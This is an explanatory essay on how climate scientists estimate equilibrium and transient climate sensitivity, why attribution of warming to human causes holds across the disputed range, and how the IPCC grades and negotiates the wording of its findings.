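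Both have to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of shells in ocean sediment. Ice sheets amplify a change in climate, but the definition of ECS leaves them out, so researchers have to estimate their effect and count it as a forcing. Sensitivity may also differ between cold and warm climates, and the IPCC has high confidence that it increases as the planet warms. Some studies of the ice-age cycles give very high estimates, including one of 10.2°C, but the IPCC gave these little weight because of uncertainty about the ice sheets and the effects of changes in the Earth's orbit.

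**Relations across models.** Researchers can use the disagreement among climate models to estimate sensitivity. They look for something measurable, such as warming since the 1970s, that is larger in the more sensitive models, then use the observed value to judge which models are closest to reality. This is called an emergent constraint. Starting in the 1970s helps because the global effect of aerosols has changed less since then than it did before, so strong aerosol cooling can less easily mask a model's high sensitivity. Two studies of this kind gave best estimates of 2.6 and 2.8°C.

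Climate models have so many variables that thousands can correlate with climate sensitivity across models by chance, so a credible correlation needs a physical explanation. A correlation can also mislead if all the models share the same error. The IPCC widened the range it took from studies of these correlations because of this risk and because many of the studies reused the same models.

### Combining the evidence

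Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, set out to do the combining formally. The 25 scientists started from a workshop at a German castle in 2015. They used Bayes' rule, which tells a person how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. In simplified form, their calculation was

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(historical record | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

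The first factor is the probability of each value of λ given what is known about feedbacks. The second is the probability of the observed historical warming if that value were correct, and the third is the probability of the evidence from past climates if it were correct. Suppose process studies made sensitivities of 3°C and 5°C equally probable, and the historical record fitted both equally well. If the evidence from past climates were four times as probable under 3°C as under 5°C, the odds would become four to one in favour of 3°C.

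Different lines of evidence can therefore give quite different ranges without contradicting each other. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of one line that puts the sensitivity above 3°C and another that puts it between 0 and 4°C. Together, the two lines place it between 3 and 4°C.

Their main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. They estimated a slightly different quantity from the ECS, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In long model runs, the equilibrium value for one doubling averaged about 6% higher, though they allowed for an error of 20% either way.

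Bayes' rule also needs a starting assumption, called a prior, and the evidence on climate sensitivity is weak enough that the choice of prior affects the result. The team's main calculation began by treating all values of each feedback as equally plausible. An alternative treated all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally plausible, which gives high values more initial weight. Across the team's tests, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C.

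The multiplication also assumes that the lines of evidence are independent. This is only roughly true, because scientists use climate models to interpret all of them, and an error common to the models could push every estimate in the same direction. Sherwood and colleagues tested for this and left emergent constraints out of the main calculation, but tests can't rule out errors that nobody has thought of.

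The IPCC reached its range of 2.5 to 4°C by judgement, guided by the same principles, rather than by a single formula. It considered a sensitivity below 1.5°C virtually impossible, but had only medium confidence in the upper limit of 5°C. Its result is close to that of Sherwood and colleagues, but this is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Piers Forster, Kyle Armour, Thorsten Mauritsen and Masahiro Watanabe worked on both.

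### Why some recent models run hotter

The models behind the 2021 report were on average more sensitive than the previous generation, and several had an ECS above 5°C. Some became more sensitive because modellers tried to make their clouds more realistic. Clouds over the Southern Ocean contain a lot of water that stays liquid below freezing, but older models had too much ice there. In those models, warming turned the ice into droplets, which reflect more sunlight, and the brighter clouds reduced the warming. Modellers corrected the error by putting in more liquid from the start. That left less ice to melt, so the clouds brightened less and the models' sensitivity rose.

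Improving a model's cloud scheme doesn't guarantee a more accurate sensitivity, because the old cloud errors may have offset other errors that remain. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues checked the models against past temperatures. Models with high and low sensitivity could both match the observed warming since 1850, probably because strong aerosol cooling offset high sensitivity in some of them. But models with an ECS above 5°C have generally warmed too much since 1975. The few of these that researchers ran for the last ice age and for ancient warm periods also failed to match the estimated temperatures. Models with an ECS below 2°C had trouble matching past climates too.

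The IPCC stopped using climate models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. A collection of models is not a random sample of possible climates. Modelling groups share code, and some adjust or discard a model whose results look wrong, so the number of models near a given value is a poor guide to its probability. The IPCC did not completely rule out the models that project the most warming, and considered them useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

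### The dispute since 2023

In *Global Warming in the Pipeline* (2023), James Hansen and colleagues challenged the IPCC's estimate, putting the ECS at 4.8°C, plus or minus 1.2°C, based mainly on the temperature difference between ice ages and the warm periods between them. Their result challenges the strongest evidence Sherwood and colleagues had found against a sensitivity above 4.5°C, which came from the last ice age.

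Part of this disagreement is about data on ice-age temperatures. If lower greenhouse gas concentrations and larger ice sheets produced a forcing of −6 watts per square metre, a cooling of 5°C would imply a sensitivity of 3.3°C, and a cooling of 7°C would imply 4.6°C. Both coolings are within the IPCC's range, so better temperature reconstructions could change the sensitivity estimate considerably.

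The disagreement is also about method. Ice-age air contained more dust, which reflected sunlight. Sherwood and colleagues count the dust as a forcing, whereas Hansen treats natural aerosol changes as a feedback. If the dust added another −1 watt per square metre to the forcing in the example, the estimate for 7°C of cooling would fall from 4.6 to 3.9°C. More measurements can't settle which treatment is right, because the two sides disagree partly about how to define sensitivity.

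In *Last Glacial Maximum Pattern Effects Reduce Climate Sensitivity Estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) corrected ice-age estimates of climate sensitivity for where the cooling occurred. Ice sheets in North America and Europe concentrated the cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify temperature changes more strongly. The planet therefore cooled more for each watt of forcing than it would warm today from added carbon dioxide. Sherwood and colleagues had left this effect out because they lacked reliable maps of ice-age temperatures. Including it gave Cooper and colleagues a median of 2.4°C from the ice-age evidence alone. When they added the other evidence, their best estimate was 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. The correction is a serious problem for estimates as high as Hansen's, though its size depends on atmospheric models and on the reconstructed temperature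 maps.

Hansen also argues that aerosols have hidden more greenhouse warming than the IPCC estimates. In the energy-balance calculation, stronger aerosol cooling implies a higher sensitivity. The data needed to test this may never exist, because nobody measured the brightness of clouds before industrial pollution began.

The newest argument uses satellite measurements of Earth's energy imbalance, which have been continuous since the early 2000s. The imbalance has grown faster than most models simulate. Myhre and colleagues (2025) looked separately at the sunlight the planet absorbs and the infrared radiation it emits. In sensitive models, rapid warming removes reflective ice and cloud, so the planet absorbs much more sunlight, while the hotter surface also emits more infrared. Both changes are smaller in models with low sensitivity. The total imbalance can be similar in both kinds of model,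 but the observed changes in sunlight and infrared resemble those in the more sensitive ones.

Satellites cannot directly show why the planet is absorbing more sunlight. Feedbacks would increase absorption, but so would cleaner air, which is not evidence about climate sensitivity. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of the Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) cites some research finding that weaker aerosol cooling has contributed to the trend in models, and one observational study finding that aerosols have had very little effect.

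Bimpiri and colleagues compared the size and growth of the imbalance in 30 models with the satellite data, after correcting for the energy that many models artificially gain or lose. Averaged over 2001–2025, 13 of the models matched the observed size. Most underestimated the growth, although the observed trend was still just within the range of uncertainty. Models with an ECS between 3 and 5°C did best. These values, which the researchers call moderate, are all at or above the IPCC's best estimate, so the result counts against low sensitivities at least as much as against very high ones.

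Estimates based on surface temperatures are more reassuring. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used warming up to 2024 to estimate the TCR at 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. This is almost the same as the IPCC's estimate of 1.8°C, with a range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. The record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly above the one based on data ending in 2019.

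In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the two kinds of evidence disagree. Surface warming from 1981 to 2024 gave a TCR of 1.7°C, and satellite data from 2001 to 2024 gave 2.4°C. Each estimate lay outside the other's 90% range, and no model reproduced both trends. Using a statistical method to remove natural fluctuations raised the temperature-based estimate by 0.1°C, and also restricting the temperature data to the satellite period raised it to 2.0°C. Their revised range for the TCR is 1.9 to 2.6°C, roughly where the temperature-based and energy-based estimates overlap. The overlap shows which values fit both sets of data, but this method is less rigorous than multiplying probabilities, as Sherwood and colleagues did, and 24 years is a short period for estimating a temperature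 trend.

Boardman's and Gyuleva's teams disagree mainly about method. Gyuleva and colleagues found that using another temperature dataset changed the result little. The choice of period and the decision to include the energy imbalance matter more. Only one satellite record of the imbalance exists, but its trend agrees well with independent measurements of ocean heat.

The choice of method depends on an unsolved question about the Pacific. Most models simulate faster warming in the east, but in the real ocean the west has warmed faster. If that is a natural fluctuation, it will eventually reverse, and recent warming understates what is to come. If the models are wrong about how the Pacific responds to greenhouse gases, the relation they show between past and future warming may be unreliable. More years of temperature data should help to distinguish between these explanations. They would do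 less to improve the estimate from the energy imbalance, where Gyuleva and colleagues find that most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the models.

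## Why the finding on cause does not depend on the exact sensitivity

Climate scientists can agree on the cause of past warming while disagreeing about sensitivity because attribution methods correct for each model's sensitivity. Suppose thermometers record 1.0°C of warming. One climate model simulates 0.8°C from human causes over the same period, and a more sensitive model simulates 1.6°C. Researchers multiply each model's fingerprint, its simulated pattern of warming, by the scaling factor that best fits the observations. If both models have the right pattern and natural causes contributed nothing, researchers get 1.0°C of human-caused warming with either model.

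| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human-caused warming (°C) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Scaling factor | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Warming attributed to people (°C) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fit could have attributed only part of the warming to people. If half of the warming had followed the sun's pattern, both scaling factors would have been half as large, and both models would have attributed 0.5°C to people.

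The algebra is short. With a single fingerprint x and observations y, the simplest version of the fit gives

β = Σxy / Σx²

Multiplying every number in the fingerprint x by k, as if the model were k times as sensitive, multiplies the top of the fraction for β by k and the bottom by k². This divides both β and its margin of error by k, so the attributed warming βx stays the same. An interval for β that was above zero stays above zero, so researchers still detect the cause.

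A finding does not depend on the exact value of a disputed quantity if it stays the same across the whole range in dispute. The IPCC (2007) stated in its fourth assessment that errors in the size of a model's forcing or response should not affect detection, provided that the large-scale pattern in space and time is correct. Estimates of equilibrium sensitivity do depend on the size of the response, and researchers can't check them directly because nobody has observed the final temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide.

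### The same test with real models

The IPCC took its comparison of 13 models from *Constraining human contributions to observed warming since the pre-industrial period* by Gillett, Kirchmeier-Young and colleagues (2021). According to figures compiled by Boardman and colleagues, the Canadian model CanESM5 has a TCR of 2.74°C and the Japanese model MIROC6 has a TCR of 1.55°C. CanESM5 simulated a significantly larger human influence than the observations support, and MIROC6 simulated a significantly smaller one. The scaled estimates from the 13 models still broadly agreed, though some had much wider ranges than others.

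Human influence was detectable with 12 of the 13 models. The exception, the Australian ACCESS-ESM1-5, has an unremarkable transient climate response of 1.95°C, but it simulated almost no warming before 1980, a timing error that scaling the size of its response cannot correct.

Other models also had errors in the pattern. For six of the 13, the differences between the observations and the fitted model varied more than internal variability could explain, possibly because those models were too cool in the middle of the twentieth century. This problem disappeared when Gillett and colleagues averaged the fingerprints of all 13 models, and they used that average for their main estimate.

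They also tested the method on simulated climates, where they knew the right answer. They set one model aside, treated its simulation of the past as if it were the observed record, and used the other 12 to estimate what each cause had contributed. Over 105 simulations, their 90% ranges contained the true contribution 91% of the time for greenhouse gases, 90% for aerosols, and only 79% for natural causes. The models they set aside differed widely in sensitivity, so this is good evidence that the method can separate the causes without knowing the exact sensitivity, although the test could not reveal an error that all the models share.

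Haustein, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *A real-time Global Warming Index*, measured the effect more directly, using a simple forcing-based model that assumes no value for climate sensitivity and underlies one of the IPCC's three estimates. They estimated human-caused warming by May 2017 at 1.01°C. They then varied the model's ratio of TCR to ECS from 0.2 to 0.8. For a TCR of 1.8°C, that range implies an ECS between 2.25°C and 9°C. The estimate of human-caused warming changed by less than 0.01°C. Uncertainty about the forcing had a much larger effect, changing the estimate by between −0.07 and +0.19°C.

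### How aerosols can hide a high sensitivity

Uncertainty about aerosols affects estimates of sensitivity far more than it affects the finding on cause. When forcing rises steadily, the warming is roughly the net forcing multiplied by the warming that each watt per square metre produces. A climate with low sensitivity and strong net forcing can therefore have warmed as much as one with high sensitivity and weak net forcing, as these invented numbers show.

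| | Weak aerosol cooling | Strong aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing (W/m²) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Aerosol forcing (W/m²) | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Net forcing (W/m²) | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Warming per W/m² (°C) | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| TCR (°C) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Warming from greenhouse gases (°C) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Change from aerosols (°C) | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Total human-caused warming (°C) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

People emit both the greenhouse gases and the aerosols, so the trade-off doesn't change the total warming that people have caused. But it makes a large difference to future warming. If countries cleaned up their air while greenhouse gases stayed at the same level, the first climate would warm by another 0.2°C and the second by another 0.9°C.

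Climate models do differ in this way. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found that total human forcing varied by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and tended to be smaller in the more sensitive ones. Much of the variation came from aerosol forcing, which differed by a factor of three. *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?* (Knutti, 2008) found the same tendency in newer models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing.

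Knutti thought this was unlikely to be chance, since modellers plausibly choose uncertain components partly by whether the result matches the observed warming. Only 7 of the 23 models he examined included the way aerosols brighten clouds. He used a simpler model to estimate what would happen if the rest added such effects. An extra −0.5 watts per square metre of forcing was enough to spoil the match with observed warming, and restoring it would have required raising the average sensitivity from 3.2 to about 5.2°C.

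Some critics concluded that the close match between models and observations gave a false sense of certainty. Knutti replied that attribution does not depend on that match, and that researchers can do it even after removing the global average trend. Natural forcings, namely the sun and volcanoes, cannot explain the observed patterns even if researchers inflate the response to them. Models with many different sensitivities can fit the record if researchers adjust the aerosols, but no such adjustment lets natural forcings explain it.

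### The argument from low sensitivity

The climate scientist Judith Curry has argued that the two findings cannot be separated. *The 50-50 argument* (Curry, 2014) cites estimates by the independent researcher Nic Lewis that put the ECS between 1.5 and 2°C, well below the models' average of about 3°C. Curry reasoned that if the true sensitivity is only 50 to 65% of what the models simulate, people may have caused only about half of the warming since 1950. She considered the IPCC's confident statement about cause inconsistent with its uncertainty about sensitivity.

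Gavin Schmidt (2014), in *IPCC attribution statements redux*, replied that Curry had overlooked the scaling. The attribution would be the same whether every model had a sensitivity of 1°C or 6°C, as long as the pattern of change stayed the same. He also pointed out that Lewis's low estimates combine low sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling, as in the first column of the table above. Under that combination, people still caused nearly all the long-term warming, so it can't support a 50-50 split.

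Curry also argued that slow natural cycles in the oceans contributed much of the warming in the late twentieth century. If that were true, both the human share and the sensitivity would be lower than most scientists think. In a passage she quotes, Lewis calculates that the TCR would be little more than 1°C if humans had caused only half of the warming from 1976 to 2000, though he adds that this is probably going too far. In this argument, low sensitivity follows from a large natural contribution, so it is not evidence for one. The argument depends on internal variability, and the heat building up in the oceans counts against it.

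### Where separability ends

Schmidt's reply concerns the sensitivity of the models. The sensitivity of the real planet is less free to vary, because something must have been strong enough to cause the warming. A fit can multiply a fingerprint by any number, but that number has to make physical sense. For 1.07°C of human-caused warming, the IPCC's best estimate for 2010–2019, the forcing required is roughly

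forcing needed = 1.07 × 3.93 / TCR

where 3.93 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

| If the TCR were (°C) | Forcing needed (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.0 |
| 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2.4 | 1.8 |

Scientists estimate the actual forcing separately, from the amounts of gases and particles in the air and how they affect radiation. Their central estimate for about the same period is 2.2 watts per square metre, and even the top of the IPCC's range for 1750 to 2019 is 3.48. A TCR of 0.3°C would require several times more forcing than anyone can account for, and a TCR of 1.0°C would still require too much. The IPCC's very likely range for the TCR, 1.2 to 2.4°C, roughly matches the plausible forcings. The finding on cause therefore holds across the range of sensitivities that scientists seriously debate, but it would conflict with a sensitivity close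 to zero.

Researchers can also reverse the calculation to estimate sensitivity from warming. With a forcing of 2.2 watts per square metre, 1.07°C of human-caused warming implies a TCR of about 1.9°C, close to the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8°C. Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett (2021) concluded that past warming is already very informative about future change. Although researchers can establish the cause without knowing the sensitivity, many estimates of sensitivity rely on having the cause right. If natural factors had produced much of the warming, those estimates would be too high.

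### Which decisions depend on which finding

People who want global warming to stop need to know that human emissions are causing it and that its effects last. The IPCC concluded in 2014 that 15 to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide, depending on the scenario, will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. It also found that surface temperatures will remain roughly constant for many centuries after net carbon dioxide emissions end. Derbyshire and Morgan (2022) quote these findings in *Is seeking certainty in climate sensitivity measures counterproductive* and note that sensitivity affects how far and how fast the planet warms, but not whether the world must decarbonise. Net emissions have to reach zero for the warming to stop, whether the ECS is 2°C or 5°C.

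The finding on cause doesn't settle how quickly to cut emissions, or whether stopping the warming is worth the cost. If doubling carbon dioxide caused only 0.2°C of warming, people might reasonably decide to live with it. The case for action also needs a lower limit on sensitivity. Knutti and Hegerl (2008) considered that limit well constrained and already useful to policymakers, even though the upper limit was much harder to establish.

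A carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit, depends on how much warming each tonne causes. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025, which leaves 0.63°C before 2°C. If each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.3°C of warming, the budget is 2.1 trillion tonnes, ignoring other gases and aerosols. That is nearly 50 years of emissions at the 2025 rate of about 43 billion tonnes a year, a figure from Forster and colleagues. If each trillion tonnes causes 0.6°C, the budget lasts only about 25 years. For the stricter limit of 1.5°C, the Thai newspaper The Nation reported in June 2026 that 130 billion tonnes remained at the start of the year, enough for about three years.

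Magnitude also determines whether a target is still achievable. The most sensitive models project more than 2°C of warming even with relatively low emissions. Boardman and colleagues used observed temperatures to narrow the projections and concluded that staying below 2°C remains feasible. Adaptation depends on magnitude too, because engineers designing a sea wall need to know how high the water may rise and how likely the worst cases are. The cause matters to them mainly because it helps predict whether the rise will continue.

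Researchers disagree about how much policy would change if the range for sensitivity narrowed. Curry (2015) emphasises that the economic value of cutting emissions depends heavily on the chance of extreme warming. Suppose damage grows with the square of the temperature rise. If warming is certain to be 3°C, it causes 9 units of damage. If 2°C and 4°C are equally likely, the average is 10, because the extra damage at 4°C exceeds the damage avoided at 2°C. On this reasoning, the economic case for rapid cuts would weaken if evidence ruled out high sensitivities and strengthen if it ruled out low ones.

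Derbyshire and Morgan accept that a narrower range might help governments adjust their policies, but they think it could also do harm. Planners may stop considering anything outside the range, and doing too little about an irreversible change is worse than doing too much. They also object that Bayesian methods, such as those of Sherwood and colleagues, cannot account for possibilities that nobody has thought to include. They would prefer governments to plan for several contrasting futures.

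Their worry is reasonable, but it concerns how people use a range more than whether to narrow it. A 66% range leaves a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside, and a planner who ignores that chance has misread the range. How much a narrower range matters depends on how a government makes decisions. A government that weighs costs against benefits could change its policy considerably if high sensitivities became less likely. One already committed to net zero would mainly revise its deadlines and adaptation plans.

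### What another field would need

Another field would need an outcome that people have already measured to build an agreed core of findings the way climate science did. Thermometers recorded the warming regardless of what anyone believed about its cause, and the scaling works only because there is a record to fit. Experts who disagree about a future event have no comparable record to correct their models against.

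The possible causes must also leave different traces, so that scientists can tell them apart. The world warmed by 0.13 to 0.15°C per decade between 1910 and 1940, about twice the average that models simulated for those years. This warming is well documented, but scientists are much less sure how much of it people caused. Schmidt explains that this is because solar and aerosol forcing are poorly known for the period, and there are no satellite data, stratospheric temperatures or good measurements of ocean heat to help separate the causes.

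The finding has to hold for every value of the disputed quantity that experts take seriously, and someone has to check this by varying the quantity, as Haustein and colleagues did. It also has to be specific enough to rule something out, as the finding on warming rules out the sun as the main cause.

Finally, experts need evidence for the limits of the disputed range, as they have for the IPCC's lower limit of 1.5°C for the ECS. If sensitivity could be anything from zero upwards, scientists could agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still disagree about whether the warming mattered. The upper limit is less certain, which makes it harder to plan for the worst case but does not weaken the finding on cause.

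## How the IPCC grades and words its findings

The IPCC has to tell governments that one result is settled while a closely related one is still uncertain. Its reports do this with a small set of terms that have fixed meanings. Governments go through each report's summary line by line before the IPCC publishes it.

### From author selection to approval

Each assessment begins with an outline, which experts draft at a scoping meeting and member governments then approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors under rules that the IPCC (2013) has amended several times. The elected bureau of each working group chooses from those nominees and from other experts known for their published work. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who worked on earlier reports. Each author team should include at least one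 person from a developing country, and normally two or more.

The lead authors write a first draft from the published literature. Where experts disagree, the authors must identify the views that have significant scientific support and give the arguments for them. Other experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a revised draft. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who took no part in writing it and help the authors deal with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors answered an objection.

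The choice of authors matters more as the literature grows. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the number of studies cited in the IPCC's first assessment equaled 60% of the number of climate studies in a large journal index. For the sixth assessment, the figure was about 15%. IPCC authors may have become more selective, but they could also be missing important results.

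Governments "accept" the full report, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not debated every sentence. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the summary must be consistent with those chapters. After acceptance, authors may make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

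About 300 delegates met online over 11 days to approve the 2021 summary on physical science. According to Bansard, Eni-ibukun and Davenport (2021) in *Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, delegates commented on each paragraph, the summary's authors withdrew to revise it, and smaller groups worked on whatever was still in dispute before the text went back to the full meeting. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it, as De Pryck and Hulme (2022) explain in *Processes*.

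A single government can therefore delay a sentence but can't easily rewrite it, because changing a finding without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. If governments can't reach a compromise, the summary can record the different views in a footnote, or they can agree to delete the passage. In 2014 they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice and reached agreement only after the authors threatened to resign.

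Governments that have approved a summary find it harder to dispute its findings in later negotiations, but they have not promised to act on them. After approving a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that it did not endorse all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that "welcomed" the report.

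### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the two scales that make up the IPCC's calibrated language. IPCC authors used these scales in 2013 and again in 2021.

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They then combine the two judgments into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They don't use a formula, but more evidence and more agreement should both raise the level. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean a 50% chance of being right.

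Likelihood does express a probability, which authors may base on statistics, model results or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
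| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap, so something with a 97% probability is "likely" as well as "extremely likely", and authors should use the most informative term. They should give a probability only if they have high or very high confidence in the analysis behind it. "About as likely as not" is for cases where the evidence suggests roughly even odds, and authors should not use it to mean that they don't know.

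Which scale scientists use depends on how much they know. If they can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they only describe the evidence and the agreement. If they know the direction but not the size of a change, they can add a level of confidence. If they can defend a range, they should attach a likelihood to it where possible. A full probability distribution is best, and it needs no special vocabulary.

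An example is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water towards Europe. McSweeney (2021), in *IPCC*, compares the 2013 and 2021 summaries. In 2013 the IPCC judged it very unlikely, a probability of at most 10%, that the currents would collapse this century. In 2021 it had only medium confidence that they would not collapse abruptly before 2100. The IPCC had decided that the evidence was no longer good enough to support a probability, not that a collapse had become more probable.

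IPCC authors can state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence and understanding are overwhelming. Governments argue about which findings qualify. At the 2021 session, Germany asked why the summary called it "virtually certain" that land will continue to warm more than the ocean, rather than stating this as fact. The authors replied that natural variability could hide the difference for a time. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, objected to passages that lacked calibrated terms. Jessica O'Reilly, in the collection by De Pryck and Hulme, argues that the Saudi delegation used such objections to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify.

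### The wording on cause and the range for sensitivity

In 1979, before the IPCC existed, a study group convened by the US National Research Council estimated in the Charney report that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The table compares that range with later ones and gives the IPCC's wording on human influence.

| Year | Human influence on the climate | Range for climate sensitivity (°C) |
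|---|---|---|
| 1979 | not an IPCC report | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 1990 | Humankind is "capable of raising" the average temperature | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate" | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | 2 to 4.5 |
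| 2013 | It is "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century | 1.5 to 4.5, no best estimate |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | 2.5 to 4, best estimate 3 |

In 2013 the IPCC raised its finding on the cause of the warming from "very likely" to "extremely likely". In the same report it widened the range for climate sensitivity and gave no best estimate, because different kinds of evidence did not agree on one. The IPCC could hardly have done both if the finding on cause depended on an exact value for sensitivity.

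The wording on cause is harder to compare across reports than it looks in the table. The IPCC first tried to standardise its terms for the 2001 report, so "discernible" in 1995 had no probability attached. The claims also differ. The 1990 sentence is about what people are able to do. The sentences from 2001 to 2013 are about what caused most of the warming, and the 2021 sentence doesn't mention what share of the warming people caused.

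The 2021 headline is therefore more certain than the 2013 one partly because it is a weaker claim. It would be true even if people had caused only a third of the warming. The word "unequivocal" applies to the existence of the human influence, and the IPCC graded its size separately, further down the summary. Even the bottom of the range given there, 0.8°C, is about three quarters of the observed warming, so the 2021 report also supports the older claim that people caused "most" of it.

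### How governments agreed on "unequivocal"

The authors' draft of the 2021 headline read only that "human influence has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg, with support from France, the UK, Jamaica and others, proposed saying that observed warming "is unequivocally caused by human influence". Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed this.

Luxembourg's sentence could mean that people had caused all of the warming. The authors responded with a version that was just as certain but claimed less: it is unequivocal that human influence "has warmed the climate system". In further talks, delegates replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", the parts where the link to human influence was beyond doubt.

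Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India said that confidence differed among the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small editorial change. So governments influenced how certain the sentence sounds, but the authors kept the wording to what they could defend.

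Governments did not always take the same side. India resisted the stronger headline but later suggested calling human influence the "sole" driver of recent sea level rise. The authors kept "very likely the main driver". The Netherlands wanted to call greenhouse gases the "dominant" driver of warming in the lower atmosphere since 1979. Saudi Arabia preferred "main", which the authors define as more than half, and that word stayed in the text.

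The paragraph on sensitivity caused less argument. Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine found the term "equilibrium climate sensitivity" too complicated for policymakers, and the authors added a definition. Japan asked to add the transient climate response, but the meeting did not accept this. The authors explained that they had rounded the temperatures because the evidence did not justify greater precision.

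The IPCC's return to giving a best estimate was an important change from 2013, when it left one out. Pearce (2013) suggested that sceptics might come to welcome the omission as an attempt by scientists to report uncertainty properly and leave the decisions to politicians. A reader of the blog replied that a range alone doesn't show how the probability is distributed within it, which anyone weighing policies needs to know. A range of 1.5 to 4.5°C with most of the probability near 2°C would justify different decisions from the same range with most of it near 4°C.

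### Did the old range act as an anchor?

Apart from the change in 2007, the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C lasted from 1979 until 2021, although climate science changed enormously in that time. *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), by van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and Shackley, argues that the range had lasted partly because it was useful to different groups of people.

Lahn's *Boundary Objects* retraces the argument that the climate sensitivity range changed in meaning while its numbers stayed the same. Modellers began by doubling carbon dioxide in their models as a standard test for comparing them. Assessment reports then needed a short way to tell policymakers how much warming to expect, so they used the spread of the models' results. In 1995 Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, presented the range to the first conference of the UN climate treaty. Policymakers took it as a measured property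 of the real climate, and their interest encouraged scientists to study it as one. Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that such concepts last because they are imprecise, which lets each group use them in its own way.

An anchor in this sense holds a debate together. In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a number that people already have in mind. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn IPCC authors about psychological anchoring, which can keep estimates closer to earlier values than the evidence justifies.

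The later history is a partial test of both ideas. If the old numbers had influenced the IPCC very strongly, it would have struggled to raise the lower limit in 2007 or to halve the width of the range in 2021. The 2021 change came a year after Sherwood and colleagues published their combined estimate. Until then, each main line of evidence had left a wide range, so the old range may have lasted mostly because nobody could justify a narrower one.

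But the new range falls within the old one, and the best estimate of 3°C is exactly the midpoint of the 1979 range. One would expect this if the Charney group had been roughly right or if later scientists had leaned on its numbers, so the overlap can't settle which explanation is correct. The narrowing shows that the IPCC could move the range once the evidence improved, but not that it did so as soon as it should have.

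The argument about meaning holds up better. In the early reports the range summarised what models produced. In 2013 it was a judgement that the real climate's sensitivity had at least a two-in-three chance of falling within it, and by 2021 the IPCC had stopped using the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. The 1990 and 2013 ranges were therefore numerically identical but meant quite different things. The idea that sensitivity gives scientists and policymakers a common language looks weaker now, because several governments found the term too difficult in 2021 and Luxembourg had it removed from one part of the summary as too technical.

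### Unlikely but very damaging outcomes

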